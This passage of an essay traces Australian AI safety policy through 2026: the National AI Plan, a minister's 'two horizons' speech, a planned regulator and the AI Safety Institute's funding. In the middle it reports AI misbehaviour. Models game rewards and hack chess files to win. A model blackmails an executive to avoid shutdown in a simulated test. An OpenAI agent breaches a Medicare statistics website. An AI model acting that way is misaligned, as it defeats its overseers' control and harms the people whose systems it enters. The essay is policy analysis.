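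The institute did not prevail. The government's National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, dropped the mandatory guardrails, Middleton writes. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, leaves existing agencies and regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise those bodies. The government also rejected a single Act, arguing that it would take too long and might leave gaps in existing laws. Sheldon, who had once recommended such an Act, came to agree.

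There is a decent case for this approach when the harm is familiar, since a medical regulator knows more about faulty diagnostic software than a new AI regulator would. But it doesn't cover the danger that McCalman and colleagues described, which arises during development and belongs to no particular field. They wanted existing regulators to handle applications and separate rules to cover frontier models, but the plan adopted only the first proposal.

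The Australian Government (2026) confirmed the position on 1 April 2026, when it finally answered the Senate committee. It said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". The government listed many measures against known harms, including an August 2024 change to the criminal law to cover sexually explicit deepfakes, a promised duty of care for online platforms and action against apps that create fake nude images. Digital Rights Watch had feared that talk of extinction would distract the government from present harms but, judging by this list, it did not.

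Hunter Jay, director of the Sydney AI Safety Space, thought catastrophic risks were the ones being neglected. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Jay complained that the government had ignored both the misuse of highly capable models, for instance to engineer a pathogen, and the loss of human control over them. Jay pointed out that a response on adopting nuclear energy would naturally discuss physical safety. The complaint about misuse is slightly too strong, because the government did mention that AI could create "new and unknown risks" to national security and that the Department of Home Affairs was coordinating a group on AI and synthetic biology. But these are passing references in a long document, and they are vaguer than the warnings in the 2024 guardrails paper. By April 2026 the government had dropped the proposed duties and softened its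 language about catastrophe.

### Charlton's speech and the plan for a regulator

The language changed again in July, when Charlton told a forum in Sydney that AI safety had two "horizons" (*AI Safety Forum*). The near one covers children's apps, medical devices and automated decisions about welfare. The far one covers biological weapons, mass persuasion, autonomous systems and "above all, misalignment", where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

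Charlton supported this with experiments. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI rewarded an AI with points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon collecting points without finishing the race. In a later test, a leading model that was losing at chess hacked the files recording the pieces' positions and forced its opponent to resign. In another, an AI agent managing a fictional company's email discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials.

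Charlton made clear that the blackmail test was a deliberately engineered simulation, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how often a model would behave this way in an ordinary office. None of the experiments supplies the probability missing from the expected-loss calculation, but they do provide evidence that misalignment happens, which makes it harder to treat loss of control as just another hypothetical disaster.

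He then made almost all of the coalition's argument, and came very close to what the letter had asked Husic to say three years earlier. He said governments had to respond to "risks we cannot yet fully evidence", because by the time the evidence was undeniable it might be too late. Good policy, he said, should keep both horizons in view "without letting either one crowd out the other".

Weatherall (2026), a law professor at the University of Sydney who had contributed to the Gradient Institute's 2023 submission, welcomed the change and wanted more ambition. Her article, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, discussed scams and fake nude images alongside AI agents that nobody yet knows how to control, and did not treat them as competing priorities.

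Charlton announced no new duty in the speech. He said that Australia does not let aircraft fly without certification and should not let unaligned AI into critical infrastructure, but he did not announce a certificate for AI or a body to issue one. He repeated that the AI Safety Institute was not a regulator and defended relying on existing agencies. The Australian Government's list of safety priorities, published that month, included surveillance pricing in shops and automated decisions by federal agencies. A new Office of AI was to design mandatory standards, but the Australian Government's *Office of AI* page described them in terms of energy and water for data centres and copyright protection for creators.

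By October the government had expanded its planned standards and was consulting on frontier model safety as well as power and water, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a plan for an AI safety regulator, prompted by an incident in June in which an OpenAI agent breached a website holding statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported the breach three months later in an email to a generic public inbox, according to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026). Charlton had said in July that such behaviour was still confined to the laboratory, and nothing the government knew at the time gave him reason to think otherwise.

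Under the six proposed standards, AI companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government;
- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as the technology and the rules change.

The standards would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and the regulator could impose heavy penalties, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). They would apply to the companies that build the models, from the development stage onwards and whatever customers use the models for. Both features are closer to what the Gradient Institute wanted in 2023 than to the three risk levels or the laws that the government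 was defending in April.

The standards are not yet in force and depend on legislation that parliament has yet to pass. The opening line of So's article describes the government as already establishing the regulator, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports only that Australia "plans to create" it.

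## The requests for international work and safety research

The coalition's other two requests did not require new duties for AI companies. Husic could work with other governments and fund safety research under existing law, so he could start on both more easily than on the guardrails.

### Why a country without frontier models would want a say

Australia buys its most advanced AI from abroad. In its interim response, the Australian Government noted that models developed overseas "can be built into applications in Australia". If a bank in Sydney builds a customer service tool on an American model, any flaw in the model can affect the tool. An Australian regulator can penalise the bank, but the developer has already decided what to test for and whether to release the model.

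Australia can still try to influence those decisions. Its researchers can test models they did not train and share their findings with developers and other governments. Its ministers also have a say in international talks, but the campaigner who commented under the organisers' forum post in July 2023 feared that they would use it badly. The campaigner thought a sceptical Australia could do real damage to global efforts because of its geopolitical position.

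Sadler developed the argument in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* (Open Forum, 2025). He said the United States was radically deregulating its technology sector, so the laboratories were less likely to deal on their own with risks such as cyber attacks and loss of control. He also warned against relying on other countries for technical expertise, because governments had used such dependence as a bargaining chip in other areas of security.

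One objection is that Britain already tests frontier models and Australia could simply read the results. Sadler's point about bargaining chips is a fair answer, although Britain has been generous with its results so far. But his point about deregulation weakens his case, because if the US government would not restrain the laboratories, the Australian government was unlikely to do so by testing their models.

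### The Bletchley commitments

The campaigner's prediction faced its first test within four months. Husic and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, attended the British summit in November 2023, where Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. Husic, in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, described it as affirming that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. The practical commitments he announced with it were more specific:

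- Australia would share expertise with Britain's new AI safety institute.
- It would work with other governments and companies on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society.
- It would support an annual "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, with Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency CSIRO, on the panel overseeing it.

Neither minister sounded opposed to the talks. In *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (Marles and Husic, 2023), a journalist asked what the risks to Australia were. Marles raised "long-term, existential risks" and said it was important to think about them early. Husic agreed that people should recognise these risks, then turned to biased data, jobs and access to health insurance. He was sceptical about robots taking over but welcomed a global framework for testing AI before release.

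At least at Bletchley, Australia was not the sceptic the campaigner had predicted. But signing the declaration was easy when the United States and China were signing too, and it required almost nothing of Australia.

Fox's seat also required few resources, and it has proved worthwhile. Britain's technology department, DSIT, published an early edition of the report as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. More than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote the 2026 edition, and Charlton cited its finding that frontier models were showing early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (the ability to recognise the circumstances they are in). The panel seat gave Australia only a small say over the report, since more than 30 countries nominated members, but an Australian minister was soon using the report to explain why loss of control deserved attention.

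### The Seoul commitment and the delay

Australia made a more expensive commitment in May 2024, when it joined a declaration at a summit in Seoul. According to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, the participants committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes", which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had all moved to create one by that August.

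The government later read the diplomatic text the same way the campaign group had. In November 2025, 18 months after Seoul, Charlton said that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute" there. Sadler had complained earlier that year that Australia was the only signatory yet to meet the commitment.

Australia was a willing signatory but was slow to spend money. In the meantime, it took part in the technical work as a founding member of the international network of safety institutes. The network has run joint exercises on how countries test models, how AI performs in different languages, and whether AI agents leak data or enable fraud and cyber attacks.

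By November 2026 Albanese had announced the planned safety regulator and called Australia "a first mover in this space", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). That was generous, since the government's own interim response had described the European Union's agreement on rules for general-purpose models nearly three years earlier. Still, the government was much less obstructive than the campaigner had expected. Outside government, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposed that Australia help verify whether countries keep their promises in future AI agreements.

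### Whether the $75.7 million paid for safety research

There is less on record about the research request. In the interim response, the government listed $75.7 million for AI from the 2023–24 budget. This included $17 million for centres that help small and medium businesses adopt AI, $21.6 million to expand the National AI Centre, and $34.5 million for graduate programmes in AI and emerging technologies. These items total $73.1 million, and the remaining $2.6 million matches that year's share of earlier funding for the National AI Centre.

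The government did not describe any of this as safety research. It credited the National AI Centre with "important research", but in the same sentence described the centre's role as leadership for the AI industry. Some graduates may have chosen to study safety, though the programmes' stated purpose was to train "job-ready AI specialists". The budget also came before the letter. On 1 June 2023, Husic was already promoting about $41 million of the money, which was for the centre and the business programme.

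Public support for safety research became clearer in 2026, when Charlton described two projects. In one, government researchers are working with the Gradient Institute to study what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. Charlton compared this to city traffic, where every driver can obey the rules and still end up in gridlock. The researchers are also studying how one agent's false information or malicious instructions might spread to others. CSIRO leads the other project, with help from British partners, on how people can oversee and check capable AI systems at scale. Charlton expected results before the end of the year.

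Both are AI safety research, but Charlton did not say how much either would cost. The organisers had asked in particular for more support in Australian universities, but neither the Gradient Institute nor CSIRO is a university. Meanwhile, the May 2026 budget put $70 million into an AI Accelerator, mainly to help the economy and government agencies use AI (Dudley-Nicholson, 2026, *Federal Budget Backs AI With $70 Million Accelerator and Major Agency Trials*).

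### How an institute became the main demand

The coalition's requests had also become more specific. In a 2024 submission to a Senate inquiry, it called for an Australian AI safety institute, and more than 40 experts backed the submission. In its 2025 election letter, the coalition asked the next government for an institute and for an AI Act with mandatory guardrails.

An institute was easier to argue for than general support for research because other countries already had institutes with known budgets. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on theirs, David Pocock, an independent senator, said, "That seems very doable to me." Lee Hickin, a Microsoft executive, also told the inquiry that Australia would benefit from joining the network of institutes.

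Microsoft's support for an institute suggests why it was politically easier than an AI Act. In March 2025 a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta complained to President Donald Trump about Australia's proposed regulation of high-risk models. Sadler argued that an institute would protect Australian interests without risking that kind of opposition. He was probably right, but companies would object less because an institute could not force them to do anything.

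### The Australian AI Safety Institute

Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the National AI Plan dropped the guardrails. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Ayres (2025) said it would operate from his department, test and monitor AI models, and advise on gaps in regulation. In *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement*, Australians for AI Safety (2025) called it a "great start" but warned that its success would depend on leadership and a focused mission.

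According to ministerial briefings released under freedom of information law in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), the government provided $29.8 million for the institute over four years from 2025–26, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The briefings describe the institute as a branch of the department with four teams. One tests advanced models and does related research, another watches for emerging risks, a third advises agencies and regulators, and the fourth manages relations with them and tracks how they respond to the risks.

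The Australian AI Safety Institute's powers are weaker than the original announcement implied. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Three months later, officials told Charlton that it was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had "no statutory powers". The statements are compatible if the institute finds problems and existing regulators enforce the law, but most people reading the announcement would have expected the institute to have stronger powers.

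Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led AI work for the Royal Australian Air Force, runs the institute. Paul Salmon, a professor who had signed the coalition's 2025 letter, was due to start as its safety science research lead in July 2026. The staff also include people who have worked at Britain's institute and Google DeepMind, though Charlton did not say how many.

The department planned to have in-house testing of frontier AI working by 30 April 2026. Charlton said in July that Australia's AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, but he did not name the models or describe any findings. Australia signed agreements in May with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise. The Australian institute's *About us* page lists memorandums of understanding with frontier laboratories, and lists CSIRO and the Australian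 Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, as technical partners.

The institute is close to the national laboratory that the coalition's 2023 media release described as missing. Good Ancestors Policy wanted a laboratory that would build safe models as well as assess them, but the institute's job does not include building models. It is also not mainly a source of research grants. It must also monitor how AI affects families, communities and businesses, and Conroy plans to work on both present harms and frontier risks. The coalition wanted both addressed together, but this is a lot of work for four teams, so the warning about a focused mission seems sensible.

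The OpenAI breach occurred in June 2026, soon after the institute began work. Testing models at release would have come too late to prevent it, because the agent was a prototype still in training. The institute also had no legal power to make OpenAI report the breach promptly, and the company has since apologised for its slow response. Under the planned standards, companies would have to tell the government quickly about such incidents, including "misaligned behavior", according to the Associated Press report in The New Indian Express.

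### Whether the institute has enough money

Critics have mostly focused on the budget. The figures below are in Australian dollars and come from the department's briefing, Weatherall, and *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report on a 2026 Senate hearing.

| Country | Funding for its institute | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.8 million over four years | About $7.5 million |
| Canada | About $50 million over five years | About $10 million |
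| Singapore | About $11 million a year | About $11 million |
| United Kingdom | About $120 million a year | About $120 million |

Australia's spending looks better when adjusted for population. Canada has about one and a half times Australia's population, so the two countries spend similar amounts per person, while Britain and Singapore each spend roughly six times as much. But spending per person is a poor guide to what an institute can do, because testing a frontier model takes much the same staff and computing power in a small country as in a large one.

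At the Senate hearing, Pocock said the government was "really out of step" with Australians' concerns about AI. Weatherall asked whether the money was enough, reported strong support at the July forum for a much larger budget, and noted that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. Kate Chaney (2026), a member of parliament, suggested up to $100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, about 13 times the current average. She argued that this was tiny compared with a $735 billion federal budget and could make Australia a world leader in AI safety. The case for a bigger testing team is good, but the promise of world leadership is less convincing because Britain would still be spending more.

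Ayres defended the budget at the hearing as a "substantial investment" and said the institute would get "stronger and better over time". The funding announced so far does not show such improvement. The institute was to receive $3.5 million in its first financial year, which leaves an average of nearly $8.8 million for each of the next three. Its annual funding is then due to fall to $7.9 million.
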